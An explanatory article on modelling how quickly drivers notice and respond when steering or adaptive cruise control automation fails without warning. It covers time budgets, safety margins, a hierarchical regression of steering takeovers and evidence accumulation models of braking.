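# Modelling how quickly drivers respond when driving automation fails without warning

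## Failures without warning and how a driver's response is timed

Many cars on sale today can hold their lane, their speed and their distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. SAE International, the engineering society whose 0-to-5 scale of driving automation is the most widely used, places these systems at Level 2. This is supervised automation, in which the driver stays responsible throughout and has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the driver may attend to other things. The SAE standard requires a Level 3 system to issue a takeover request, an alert asking the driver to resume control, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. Levels 4 and 5 require nothing of the person inside.

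Automation can also fail without alerting the driver. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, call this a silent failure and say it can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it cannot detect, or misses or misclassifies something on the road. The driver then has to notice the problem unaided before responding.

Their example of a lane-keeping failure is a car that loses track of one lane boundary and begins to follow another marking. The car drifts towards the edge and no alert sounds. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) studied a braking failure in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, in which drivers followed a van in a simulator. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a set gap, held the car at up to 100 km/h and 2.5 seconds behind the van. Two of the six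 times the van braked, the cruise control did not respond, and the car continued at 100 km/h unless the driver intervened. Cruise control alone counts as Level 1, but the driver's supervisory job is the same. Afterwards, 27 of the 49 drivers wrote that the missing or inadequate braking had alerted them, 12 wrote that the gap had shrunk too far, and 9 had noticed no failure.

Two fatal crashes made the problem widely known. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a truck in Florida that the system had failed to identify. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while a human operator sat behind the wheel. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, cite both as perception failures that escalate when the driver does not know a hazard is there.

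### Starting and stopping the clock

A takeover request gives researchers an obvious moment to start timing. ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. This definition leaves some room in deciding when manual driving starts, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Some researchers stop timing at the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand returning to the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate control input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel.

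Without a takeover request, it is also unclear when to start timing the driver's response. Timing could start when the fault occurs, when the hazard first becomes visible, or when the automation disengages. Li and colleagues reconstruct two crashes of Level 2 cars that show these moments can be far apart.

In October 2022 a car left a highway by a curved ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its automated steering cut out 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail, and the rest of the system cut out 1.75 seconds before, both without warning. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the impact. Response latency is the time from the start of the failure to the driver's first control action, so it was 1.65 seconds measured from the loss of steering and 1.0 second measured from full disengagement. It would be longer if the excessive speed were treated as the failure, because that began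 earlier.

The other crash, in December 2022, is harder to describe with a single latency. A car on a straight, lit expressway ran into a construction vehicle. The system was driving until the driver took over 1.49 seconds before impact, so the latency measured from disengagement is zero. But the record begins 10 seconds before impact, with the obstacle 250 metres ahead and nothing blocking the view, and the latency measured from that point is 8.5 seconds.

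*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic generally, there is often no clear event from which to time a response. It adds that drivers often act in anticipation, for instance by slowing before the car ahead brakes for a red light, in which case a response time hardly means anything. It proposes timing responses from the onset of surprising evidence, meaning evidence that conflicts with what the driver expected. Applying this to road recordings takes some work, which is covered later with the comparison of models and road data.

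Simulators avoid the difficulty because the experimenter decides when the failure begins. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues started timing when the van began to slow and stopped at the driver's first braking. Mole and colleagues started when they added a constant error to the car's rate of turn and stopped when the driver pulled a paddle behind the steering wheel. The paddle gives a clean signal, but drivers do not take over a car that way on the road. Because a small steering error takes a while to become visible as drift, the latency Mole and colleagues measured for mild failures includes that wait.

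A simulator experiment by Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), reported in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, shows how the response times measured for one set of drivers depend on how they are timed. The researchers wanted figures that accident investigators could use in court, and they reproduced a failure they had observed in a Volkswagen and a Tesla. Regulations limit the sideways acceleration that a partially automated driving system may apply to 3 m/s², so in a tight enough curve the car cannot turn sharply enough and runs wide. In the experiment, 31 drivers had the system on when the car crossed the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle, 2.75 seconds from collision. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the crossing. Twenty-nine of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees.

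On average, drivers' hands first moved 0.37 seconds after the car crossed the line. The wheel reached 5 degrees, the angle that overrode the system, 0.44 seconds later, and its largest angle 0.65 seconds after that. Adding these averages gives latencies from the line crossing of 0.81 seconds to the override and 1.46 seconds to the largest angle.

| Clock stops at | Clock starts at the centre line | Clock starts at the warning |
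|---|---|---|
| First hand movement | 0.37 s | 0.02 s |
| Wheel turned 5 degrees | 0.81 s | 0.46 s |
| Largest wheel angle | 1.46 s | 1.11 s |

A response 0.02 seconds after a warning is too fast to be a reaction to it. The drivers were responding to the road, as they all said in the questionnaire, so Paula and colleagues time the response from the centre line. They report a total steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for manual driving. Their range covers the time up to the largest wheel angle and is the sum of the confidence intervals for the average of each stage. It therefore shows how precisely the experiment estimates the average driver's reaction time, and individual times vary more widely.

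### Time budget and safety margin

Mole and colleagues argue that a driver's reaction time is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows the car's speed and heading and the shape of the road when the driver acts. For example, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds has 4.5 seconds left to steer if the car would have left its lane after 6 seconds, but only a tenth of a second if it would have left after 1.6 seconds.

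Two further quantities supply that context. The time budget is the time from the start of the failure to the lane departure or collision if the driver does nothing, so a smaller budget means a more severe failure. The safety margin at takeover is what remains of it when the driver acts. For steering failures researchers measure the margin as time to lane crossing, the time before the vehicle leaves its lane on its present path. For braking they use time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. The three quantities are tied together by subtraction:

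safety margin at takeover = time budget − response latency

In the curve experiment of Paula and colleagues, the time budget before collision was 2.75 seconds, so a driver who turned the wheel 5 degrees after 0.81 seconds had 1.94 seconds left. The car had already reached the centre line when timing began, so no driver could have stayed in lane. All 31 drivers entered the oncoming lane and spent an average of 1.91 seconds there.

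The guardrail crash also has two margins. The car left its lane 0.65 seconds after the steering cut out, and the driver acted after 1.65 seconds, so the margin to the lane boundary was minus one second. The margin to the guardrail was about 0.75 seconds, or some 22 metres at 104 km/h, which was too little to avoid the crash. A positive margin means only that the driver acted before the car reached the boundary. Whether the driver can still avoid a crash depends on the speed and on what the driver does next.

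Subtracting the driver's latency from the time budget works only if both start from the same instant and the car keeps to its course until the driver acts. Mole and colleagues designed their steering failures so that the subtraction is exact. When a car ahead is braking, the usual formula for time to collision, distance divided by closing speed, overestimates the time left because it treats the closing speed as constant. Suppose the van in the earlier example is about 69 metres ahead at 100 km/h and brakes at 3.5 m/s², one of the rates in the experiment. A driver who does nothing hits it after about 6.3 seconds, so a driver who brakes after 3 seconds has 3.3 seconds left at that moment. The formula gives 54 metres divided by 10.5 metres per second, or 5.1 seconds.

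Wang and colleagues time the takeover backwards from the collision. In their simulator, drivers met pedestrians, parked cars and roadworks that the automation had missed, and on average took control 1.1 seconds before impact. The study counted 10 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel as a takeover. This gives the safety margin directly, without having to decide when the failure began, but it does not show whether a driver responded slowly or had little time to respond.

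### Describing how responses vary

Models of takeover predict a spread of responses, and describing that spread requires a few statistical terms. In an invented example, three drivers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each meet four silent failures, two with a time budget of 2 seconds and two with a budget of 4. These are their latencies in seconds.

| Driver | 2 s budget | 4 s budget | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
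| Ana | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.4, 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.6, 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Chloe | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.1, 2.7 | 1.9 |

A distribution describes which values occur and how often. The twelve latencies range from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds and average 1.6. Eight are at or below the average, and the other four stretch out above it. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, and Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times typically have it. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave too little for the slowest responses. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from the average.

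A regression coefficient is the average change in one quantity when another goes up by one unit. The three imagined drivers average 1.2 seconds with the 2-second budget and 2.0 seconds with the 4-second budget. Two extra seconds of budget go with 0.8 seconds more latency, so the coefficient is 0.4. The average safety margin rises from 0.8 to 2.0 seconds, which gives a coefficient of 0.6. The two coefficients must add up to 1, because any part of an extra second that the driver does not use stays in the margin. When the failure is milder, these drivers respond more slowly but are also safer, which is the pattern that Mole and colleagues found in their steering experiment.

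The coefficient of 0.4 applies to the group as a whole. Ana's latency rises by 0.3 seconds for each extra second of budget, Ben's by 0.4 and Chloe's by 0.5. A model that includes these driver-specific coefficients can account for people who react differently to the same change in severity.

Between-driver variation is the spread of the drivers' own averages, here from 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. Within-driver variation is the spread of one person's responses from one occasion to the next. Ben met the 4-second failure twice and responded in 1.6 seconds one time and 2.4 seconds the other, a bigger gap than that between Ana's and Chloe's averages. If most of the variation lay between drivers, a car could identify slow drivers and adjust to them, but if most of it lies within drivers, even knowing Ben's average precisely would not help much in predicting his next response.

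### Why takeover times measured from a request do not transfer

Most published takeover times come from experiments in which the car asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Liang and colleagues, whose review covers 100 articles, compared these times with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14.

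A takeover time from this literature, such as 2.72 seconds, is a poor estimate of how long a driver takes to respond to a silent failure, mainly because it is measured from the takeover request. It covers only what the driver does after learning that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the response also includes finding that out, which is sometimes the longest part. A sound or vibration also speeds drivers up. Takeover times in the pooled studies were shorter with such a request than with a purely visual one or none, an effect covered in the section on how the situation changes response time.

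Adding a fixed allowance for detection would not correct the figure, because other differences shorten the response. Drivers in Level 3 experiments may be reading or watching a video when the request comes, while a supervising driver should already be watching the road. The researcher also sets the time budget in request experiments, commonly at 7 seconds, and drivers tend to take longer when they have longer. In a silent failure, the time available depends on the road situation. In the guardrail crash, the driver had 0.65 seconds before the car reached the edge of the lane.

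The ends of the range are averages from particular experimental conditions, so some individual drivers will have fallen outside it. Zhang and colleagues also included studies of Level 2 systems, and responses to critical events as well as to take-over requests. Their data may therefore include a few silent failures, but we can't identify them from the range alone.

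## A hierarchical model of steering takeovers

To predict how drivers respond to silent failures, researchers need to observe drivers during such failures, but before 2020 they had rarely done this for steering. Mole and colleagues knew of only a handful of experiments in which automated steering failed with no alert, or with only an icon that the driver might not be looking at. Each covered a few situations. Drivers usually responded within one or two seconds when the need to steer was urgent and obvious, though they could take much longer to steady the car afterwards.

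Mole and colleagues wanted to predict how drivers would respond to untested failures. They varied the severity of the failure over a wide range, put each driver through almost 200 trials, and fitted a regression to both the average and the spread of the responses. They registered their plan in advance and published the data and code.

### The experiment

Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, took part. Seventeen held a UK driving licence. The researchers excluded one person who kept moving the wheel while the automation was driving, which left 19.

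The simulator had a seat, a force-feedback steering wheel and a large screen, but no motion and no engine sound. In each 15-second trial the car travelled at a constant 8 m/s (about 18 mph) along an empty road 3 metres wide. The road was straight for the first 2 seconds, then followed a bend with a radius of 80 metres. The "automation" was a recording of a practised driver who had kept close to the middle of the road, and the wheel moved to match it. Participants rested their hands loosely on the wheel and had to keep the vehicle within the road edges. When they pulled the paddle they got control immediately.

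Every trial contained a failure, in which the simulator began adding a constant error to the car's rate of turn at some point in the bend. It phased the error in over half a second because a sudden jump would have been easy to spot. A car going round this bend at 8 m/s turns by 5.73 degrees every second. The most severe failure cancelled this turn completely, so the car went straight and reached the road edge after 2.23 seconds.

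Milder failures used smaller errors, such as 0.30 degrees per second, which gave a time budget of 9.55 seconds. That error is 19 times smaller than the most severe one, but the time budget is only about four times as long because the sideways drift grows roughly with the square of time. The simulated car was a single point, so "reaching the edge" means that the middle of the car got there. A real car's wheels would cross earlier.

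Drivers learn to expect failures if the same few are repeated, but without repetition a researcher cannot tell how much one person's responses to the same failure vary. Mole and colleagues used 28 failure conditions, four repeated and 24 shown once. The repeated failures had time budgets of 2.23, 4.68, 7.12 and 9.55 seconds, and each occurred six times, always 6 seconds into the trial and with the same recording. The other 24 had budgets from 2.95 to 19.51 seconds, began between 5 and 9 seconds into the trial, and used four different recordings. In about 70% of these 24, the car turned too little for the bend, and in the rest it turned too much.

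Each driver completed 192 trials, supervising the automation in all of them and also doing an auditory memory task in half. In the memory task, drivers listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button on the wheel whenever they heard either of two target letters, and reported at the end how often each target had come up. Some drivers did the memory trials first and others last. The task left their eyes free, and they could press the button with their thumbs while keeping their fingers near the paddles. Any slowing caused by the task would therefore come from mental load rather than from looking away or reaching.

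Participants responded correctly to the letters 92.6% of the time. Those who did worse on the letters were not substantially faster at catching failures, so there was little sign that people neglected one task for the other.

Nobody took over after the car had left the road. In 9 trials (0.25%), a driver took over in time but still ran off the road. These are very good results, and the setting helped. The drivers were young, there was no traffic and little to look at except the road, and after a few trials everyone knew that a failure was coming. The lack of motion and sound may have made the task harder, since in a real car a driver might feel or hear that something is wrong.

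### The equations

The model predicts the safety margin at takeover. In this experiment the margin and the latency add up to the time budget, so predicting the margin also predicts the latency.

For a given driver and a given failure, the model treats the margin as a draw from a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve:

margin ~ Normal(m, s)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Both depend on the failure and on the memory task:

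m = b0 + bF·F + bL·L + bFL·F·L

ln s = a0 + aF·ln F + aL·L

F is the time budget in seconds. L is 1 in trials with the memory task and 0 otherwise. In the first equation, b0 is the starting level, bF is the extra margin for each extra second of budget, and bL is the change in margin with the memory task. The term with bFL also lets the memory task change the slope, in case mental load delays drivers more in mild failures than in severe ones.

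An ordinary regression would use a single standard deviation throughout. That would have fitted these data badly, because responses to mild failures were much more scattered than responses to severe ones. The second equation therefore lets the spread change. It predicts the logarithm of s because a standard deviation cannot be negative. Undoing the logarithm makes the equation easier to read:

s = e^a0 × F^aF × e^(aL·L)

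If aF equals 1, the spread is a fixed fraction of the time budget, e^a0. The memory task raises or lowers the spread by a percentage.

What makes the model hierarchical is that every driver has a separate copy of all seven coefficients. For the invented drivers Ana, Ben and Chloe, bF would be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The model assumes that such values come from a population distribution and estimates the distribution together with the individual values. For driver j:

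(b0j, bFj, bLj, bFLj) ~ multivariate normal centred on (b0, bF, bL, bFL)

(a0j, aFj, aLj) ~ multivariate normal centred on (a0, aF, aL)

A multivariate normal distribution is a bell curve for several quantities at once. It describes how much each coefficient varies between drivers and whether coefficients are correlated, for example whether drivers with a high starting level tend to have a shallow slope. The model draws the two groups of coefficients separately, so it leaves out any tendency for drivers who take over late to also be more erratic.

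The model predicts the responses of people outside the experiment by drawing an imaginary driver from the population distribution, drawing that driver's response to a given failure, and repeating this thousands of times. Mole and colleagues found that most of the spread in these predictions came from variation within individual drivers.

They fitted all the models with Bayesian methods, which give a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of a single best value. They started from a simple model, added terms one at a time, and kept a term only if it improved predictions of data left out of the fit and had a clear interpretation.

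### Responses outside the recorded range

The margin can never be longer than the time budget, because the driver would have acted before the failure began. Drivers did take over too early in 2.5% of trials, and the researchers removed these. In the model they truncated the normal distribution at F, so longer margins have zero probability. The truncation makes almost no difference for a typical driver. In the most severe failure, such a driver's margins centre on 1.13 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the cut-off at 2.23 seconds is six standard deviations away.

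A bigger problem was that 14.4% of the remaining trials reached the 15-second limit before the driver had taken over. These responses are censored, meaning the researchers know only that the driver would have acted after the trial ended, with a smaller margin than was left at that point.

Suppose a failure with a budget of 15 seconds begins 6 seconds into the trial. The trial ends 9 seconds later, when the car is still 6 seconds from the edge. According to the fitted coefficients, the average driver's margins for such a failure centre on 5.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.1, so about 59% of this driver's responses would come too late to record. A researcher who dropped the trials that ended before the driver responded would keep only the quickest responses and calculate an average margin of about 6.8 seconds, more than a second too long.

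The model avoids this error by using the probability of the particular margin for each recorded takeover and the total probability of all margins below 6 seconds for each censored one, since the researchers know only that a censored margin fell in that range.

This correction depends on the normal distribution being right in the region where no responses were recorded. By the same calculation, the average driver would not have acted before the trial ended if the budget was longer than about 10 to 16 seconds, depending on when the failure began. For the mildest failures, the model is therefore based on the quickest responses and an assumption about the rest. In Mole and colleagues' equation, the spread keeps growing with the budget. They think it more likely that the spread levels off at some point, but they could not estimate where from the censored data.

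### What the estimates mean

The 95% intervals below have a direct reading: given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the coefficient lies inside.

| Coefficient | What it describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Starting level of the margin (s) | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| bF | Extra margin per extra second of budget (s) | 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.41 |
| bL | Change in margin with the memory task (s) | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
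| bFL | Change in the slope with the memory task | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| a0 | Starting level of the log spread | −2.47 | −2.70 to −2.26 |
| aF | How the spread grows with the budget | 0.96 | 0.84 to 1.09 |
| aL | Change in the log spread with the memory task | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The most important number is the slope bF. For each extra second of budget, drivers take over 0.64 seconds later and with 0.36 seconds more margin.

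Mole and colleagues describe the intercept b0 as the limit of how quickly drivers can respond, which is hard to reconcile with their equation. Without the memory task, the equation gives a latency of 0.64·F − 0.33, which reaches zero at a budget of about half a second. Drivers cannot respond instantly, so the relationship must stop being linear somewhere below 2.23 seconds, the shortest budget in the experiment. The intercept is better read as the value that positions the line correctly over the range they tested.

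The memory task reduced drivers' margin by about a tenth of a second. The effect is small but fairly certain, with a 98% probability that bL is below zero. The interaction bFL is close to zero, so the reduction is about the same in severe and mild failures.

The value of aF is close to 1, so the spread grows almost in proportion to the time budget. Since e^−2.47 is about 0.08, one driver's responses to the same failure have a standard deviation of roughly 8% of the budget. The memory task raised the spread by about 10%, though the true figure could be anywhere from a 2% reduction to a 22% increase. (The upper limit for aL in the table, 0.24, would correspond to 27%. The paper's two figures do not match.)

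With these numbers one can work out what the average driver does, meaning a driver whose coefficients all equal the population values. Take a failure with a budget of 4 seconds. Without the memory task:

margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × 4 = 1.77 s

latency = 4 − 1.77 = 2.23 s

With the memory task:

margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × 4 − 0.10 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.63 s

latency = 4 − 1.63 = 2.37 s

The standard deviation is about 0.32 seconds without the memory task and 0.35 with it. Without the task, about two thirds of this driver's latencies fall between 1.9 and 2.55 seconds. The task adds 0.14 seconds, which is less than half a standard deviation, so a single response is not enough to tell whether the driver was doing the task.

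Here are the same calculations for the four failures that drivers met repeatedly, with all figures in seconds.

| Time budget | Latency, supervising only | Margin, supervising only | Standard deviation | Latency, with memory task | Margin, with memory task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| 4.68 | 2.67 | 2.01 | 0.37 | 2.81 | 1.87 |
| 7.12 | 4.23 | 2.89 | 0.56 | 4.40 | 2.72 |
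| 9.55 | 5.78 | 3.77 | 0.74 | 5.98 | 3.57 |

By these figures, the memory task delays the average driver by 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. Mole and colleagues found a similar average delay of 0.19 seconds when they simply compared each driver's median latency in these four failures with and without the task.

### Neither a fixed reaction time nor a fixed margin

Two simple rules for when drivers act predict different values of bF, the slope for the margin. If drivers had a fixed reaction time, each extra second of budget would add a second to the margin, and bF would be 1. If they kept a fixed margin, always waiting until the car was equally close to the edge, each extra second would add a second to the latency, and bF would be 0. The estimate of 0.36, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.41, is far from both values.

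The average driver responds to the 4-second failure after 2.23 seconds, 1.77 seconds before the car would reach the edge. A driver who always took 2.23 seconds would act just as the car reached the edge in the most severe failure, and with 7.3 seconds to spare in the 9.55-second one. A driver who always acted 1.77 seconds from the edge would need to respond within half a second in the most severe failure, and would wait almost 8 seconds in the 9.55-second one. The average driver in the model falls between these two rules, taking 1.1 seconds in the most severe failure and 5.8 seconds in the 9.55-second one.

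This also holds for individuals. The slope varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about 95% of drivers should have slopes between roughly 0.16 and 0.56. This estimated variation is too small for the average of 0.36 to have come from a mix of drivers who follow one rule and drivers who follow the other.

Drivers who get a takeover request also take longer to respond when they have more time, and Liang and colleagues report that their takeovers are generally better with more time.

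To explain responses that fall between the two rules, Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see over time and act once the total is large enough. A small error would then take longer to trigger a response but would still be small when the driver responds. The average latencies fit this explanation. When drivers took over, the car was pointing about 5 degrees away from the direction of the road in the most severe failure and less than 2 degrees away in the 9.55-second failure.

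Two later experiments by the same group agree with this, as people responded at a larger error when the error was growing faster. In *Steering is initiated based on error accumulation* (Goodridge, Mole and colleagues, 2022), 20 people steered manually towards a line on the ground. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent-failure experiment with 50 drivers.

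The slope of 0.36 alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on which error the driver adds up. At constant speed, the sum of small errors in direction is proportional to how far the car has drifted sideways. A driver who adds up these errors would therefore take over at the same moment as one who waits for the car to drift a fixed distance.

### How hard drivers steered

Taking over in time is only useful if the driver then steers enough, as the nine road departures after timely takeovers show. Mole and colleagues note that a popular model of manual steering could reproduce a car's path after a silent failure but not the driver's wheel movements. They therefore built a second model for those movements.

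Drivers typically made one large turn of the wheel and then several smaller corrections. The large turn, measured as the biggest change in wheel angle within 2 seconds of the takeover, peaked after 0.64 seconds on average. Its size correlated closely with other signs of forceful steering, such as how fast the driver turned the wheel (correlation 0.87).

The second model has the same structure as the first, but it predicts the logarithm of the wheel angle from the logarithm of T, the safety margin at takeover:

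ln(angle) ~ Normal(m, s)

m = c0 + cT·ln T + cL·L + cTL·ln T·L

Here too the coefficients vary from driver to driver, while s is the same throughout. The estimate of c0 is 3.57 (interval 3.49 to 3.67) and that of cT is −0.85 (−0.94 to −0.76). For the memory task, cL is −0.13 (−0.22 to −0.03), and the interaction cTL is 0.01, with an interval that spans zero. Turning the logarithms back into degrees gives a power law, in which the angle depends on the margin raised to a fixed power:

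typical angle = 35.7° × T^−0.85, and 12% less with the memory task

The "typical" angle is the median, so half of the responses are larger and half smaller. A driver who takes control 2 seconds from the edge typically turns the wheel by about 20 degrees, one who is 1 second away by 36 degrees, and one who is half a second away by 64 degrees. Halving the time to the edge multiplies the angle by 1.8.

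If the angle were exactly inversely proportional to the margin, the power would be −1 and halving the margin would double the angle. Several models of braking use nearly this relationship, with drivers braking in proportion to the inverse of time to collision. The similarity suggests that drivers scale steering and braking to the time left in much the same way.

The second model also showed an effect of the memory task that did not appear in a comparison of averages. The average wheel angles with and without the task differed by only 0.21 degrees, even though drivers took over later when doing the task and later takeovers went with larger wheel angles in all four repeated failures.

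In the model, the memory task has two effects on steering that nearly cancel out. In the most severe failure, it cuts the average driver's margin from 1.13 to 1.01 seconds, which would normally increase steering by about 10%. But at any given margin, drivers doing the task steered about 12% less (interval 3% to 20%), so the average driver steers 31 degrees instead of 32. In the 9.55-second failure, the shorter margin adds only 5%, and the angle is about 11 degrees instead of 12.

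An earlier silent-failure experiment found wheel angles about 15% larger in distracted drivers, but it did not account for how late they took over. Researchers disagree about why mental load would weaken steering, and some studies of manual driving have found that mental load improves lane keeping.

In this experiment, drivers doing the memory task drifted on average 0.1 metres closer to the road edge, and they had room to do so on a 3-metre road at 18 mph. Mole and colleagues caution that the exact sizes of their steering coefficients may depend on details of their study, such as how the simulated car handled. In particular, the 35.7 degrees should not carry over to motorway speeds, where a much smaller turn of the wheel produces the same change of course.

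## Evidence accumulation and late braking

Mole and colleagues suggested that drivers add up the steering error they see and act once the total is large enough. Models of braking similarly assume that the driver adds up how fast the car ahead appears to grow. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues applied such a model to drivers who brake late when adaptive cruise control fails, and compared two explanations for the delay. Drivers may expect the system to brake and so take longer to notice that it has not, or supervising the system may make them less alert.

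### Looming and the accumulator

Looming is the growth of an approaching object's image in the eye. Suppose the van in the earlier braking example is 2 metres wide. From 69 metres away it fills about 1.7 degrees of the driver's view. Three seconds after it starts to brake at 3.5 m/s², it is 54 metres away, fills 2.1 degrees and is widening by 0.41 degrees per second. Dividing the image's size by its rate of widening gives a time to collision of 5.1 seconds, the same as dividing distance by closing speed. The driver can get this figure from the image alone, without knowing the van's distance, speed or width. Modellers use the inverse because it rises with the danger. Here it is 0.19 per second, which means the van's image is growing at a rate of 19% a second.

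Researchers traditionally treated reaction time as a characteristic of the driver, which age or expectation might change. Experiments and road recordings have since suggested that the timing of emergency braking depends largely on how fast the situation develops. Some models therefore have the driver brake when looming reaches a threshold. In an evidence accumulation model, the driver adds looming up over time and brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used this equation, from a 2017 model by Svärd and colleagues:

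dA/dt = k·e(t) − m + noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence, A, reaches 1. The signal e(t) is the looming the driver sees minus the looming the driver expects, and the gain k sets how much a given signal adds to A. The term m stands for all other evidence for and against braking, and a positive m slows the accumulation. Random noise, which averages zero, makes the model give a distribution of latencies for each situation.

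The idea of subtracting expected looming comes from predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds mainly to prediction errors. A driver following a car at a steady distance expects no looming, so any looming counts entirely as error.

### A worked example

This example is a calculation from the published equation, with m and the noise set to zero. The driver's car travels at 100 km/h, the gap D to the van is 69.4 metres, and the van brakes at a = 3.5 m/s². The driver expects no looming. After t seconds the closing speed is a·t and the gap is D − a·t²/2, so

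looming = a·t / (D − a·t²/2)

Adding this up from the start gives the natural logarithm of the original gap divided by the current gap, and A is k times that. The driver brakes when A reaches 1, which happens when the gap has shrunk to exp(−1/k) of its original length. The time this takes is

t = √(2D(1 − exp(−1/k))/a)

Before their experiment, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated k at 2.7 from earlier studies of manual driving. Their own data gave 4.8 for drivers using ordinary cruise control and, under the explanation based on alertness, 1.6 for drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed.

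| Gain k | Share of the gap lost before braking | Response latency |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 19% | 2.7 s |
| 2.7 | 31% | 3.5 s |
| 1.6 | 46% | 4.3 s |

The time budget is the time until a driver who does nothing hits the van, which is √(2D/a), or 6.3 seconds. By the two formulas, the latency is a fixed share of this budget: 43% for a gain of 4.8, 56% for 2.7 and 68% for 1.6. The share stays the same however hard the van brakes, as long as the van is still moving when the driver responds.

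The same pattern appeared in the steering experiment, where latency rose by 0.64 seconds for each extra second of time budget. An evidence accumulation model produces this pattern without any special assumption about severity. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues reviewed 60 articles on driver models and found that only accumulation models could reproduce the roughly linear rise of takeover time with time budget (*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, 2021).

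The formula has two weaknesses. First, like the steering equation, it allows impossibly short latencies when the budget is small, because it omits the fixed time that many accumulators add for seeing the signal and moving the foot. The gain has to make up for that missing time. Second, without noise, adding up looming is equivalent to braking when the van's image has grown by a fixed factor, which is 1.23 for a gain of 4.8. Average latencies therefore cannot show whether drivers add up looming, just as the average slope could not settle the question for steering.

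### Two accounts of late braking

Ordinary cruise control holds the set speed whatever the van ahead does, so the driver knows they must do all the braking. A driver with adaptive cruise control has reason to expect the car to slow down. Even when the system works, the van looms somewhat, because it comes closer before the car has slowed to match its speed.

In the first account, the driver expects exactly this looming and adds up only the excess. The error signal is smaller than it would be with ordinary cruise control, so A takes longer to reach 1. The gain, m and noise stay the same. By the same algebra as before, a driver with a gain of 4.8 brakes when the gap has shrunk to 81% of what a working system would have left. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the driver knows exactly how the system would have responded.

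The second account explains late braking by lower arousal rather than by expectations. Monitoring a system that rarely needs help can produce passive fatigue, a drop in arousal that comes from having too little to do. Laboratory studies have found that changes in arousal affect response times as changes in gain would. In this account, the driver still treats all looming as unexpected, but the same amount of looming adds less to A.

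Seppelt and Lee had published a simpler rule in 2015, in which the driver brakes a fixed 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. In the worked example, this threshold is reached at 3.5 seconds, so the driver brakes at 5.0 seconds, leaving 1.3 seconds before impact.

McDonald and colleagues describe the rule as part of a larger model of what the driver believes the automation is doing. In that model, the driver responds to a takeover request at once if the belief is correct, and otherwise relies on cues such as time to collision. The rule predicts the average latency but not the spread around it. It also does not cover manual driving, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of a driver's delay comes from using the automation.

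Before their experiment, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues set the reduced gain at 1.1, which made its latencies similar to those of the expected-looming account. Seppelt and Lee's rule also gave nearly the same latencies. For the worked example, the formula gives 4.9 seconds with a gain of 1.1, and the rule gives 5.0. The researchers therefore could not distinguish these explanations by average latency alone, so they looked at how the delay changed with braking severity.

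With a lower gain, the latency is a larger share of the time budget. Both the latency and the delay relative to ordinary cruise control therefore shrink as the van brakes harder. The expected-looming account predicts that the delay changes much less.

### The simulator experiment

The experiment took place in a simulator with a moving base and a real car cabin. None of the 49 drivers used adaptive cruise control in their own car, though some had tried it. Each drove for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, then about 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control. The researchers kept this order for everyone because drivers who had already experienced a failure might have behaved differently with ordinary cruise control.

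The van braked six times in each drive, about two and a half minutes apart. It always braked where the road narrowed to one lane with a barrier alongside, which encouraged drivers to brake instead of steering around the van. The first two events had decelerations of 2.5 and 4.5 m/s², and adaptive cruise control handled both. The cruise control failed at the third and sixth events, when the van braked at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s² depending on the driver's group. The first drive had the same decelerations at the same points, so the researchers could compare each driver with and without adaptive cruise control.

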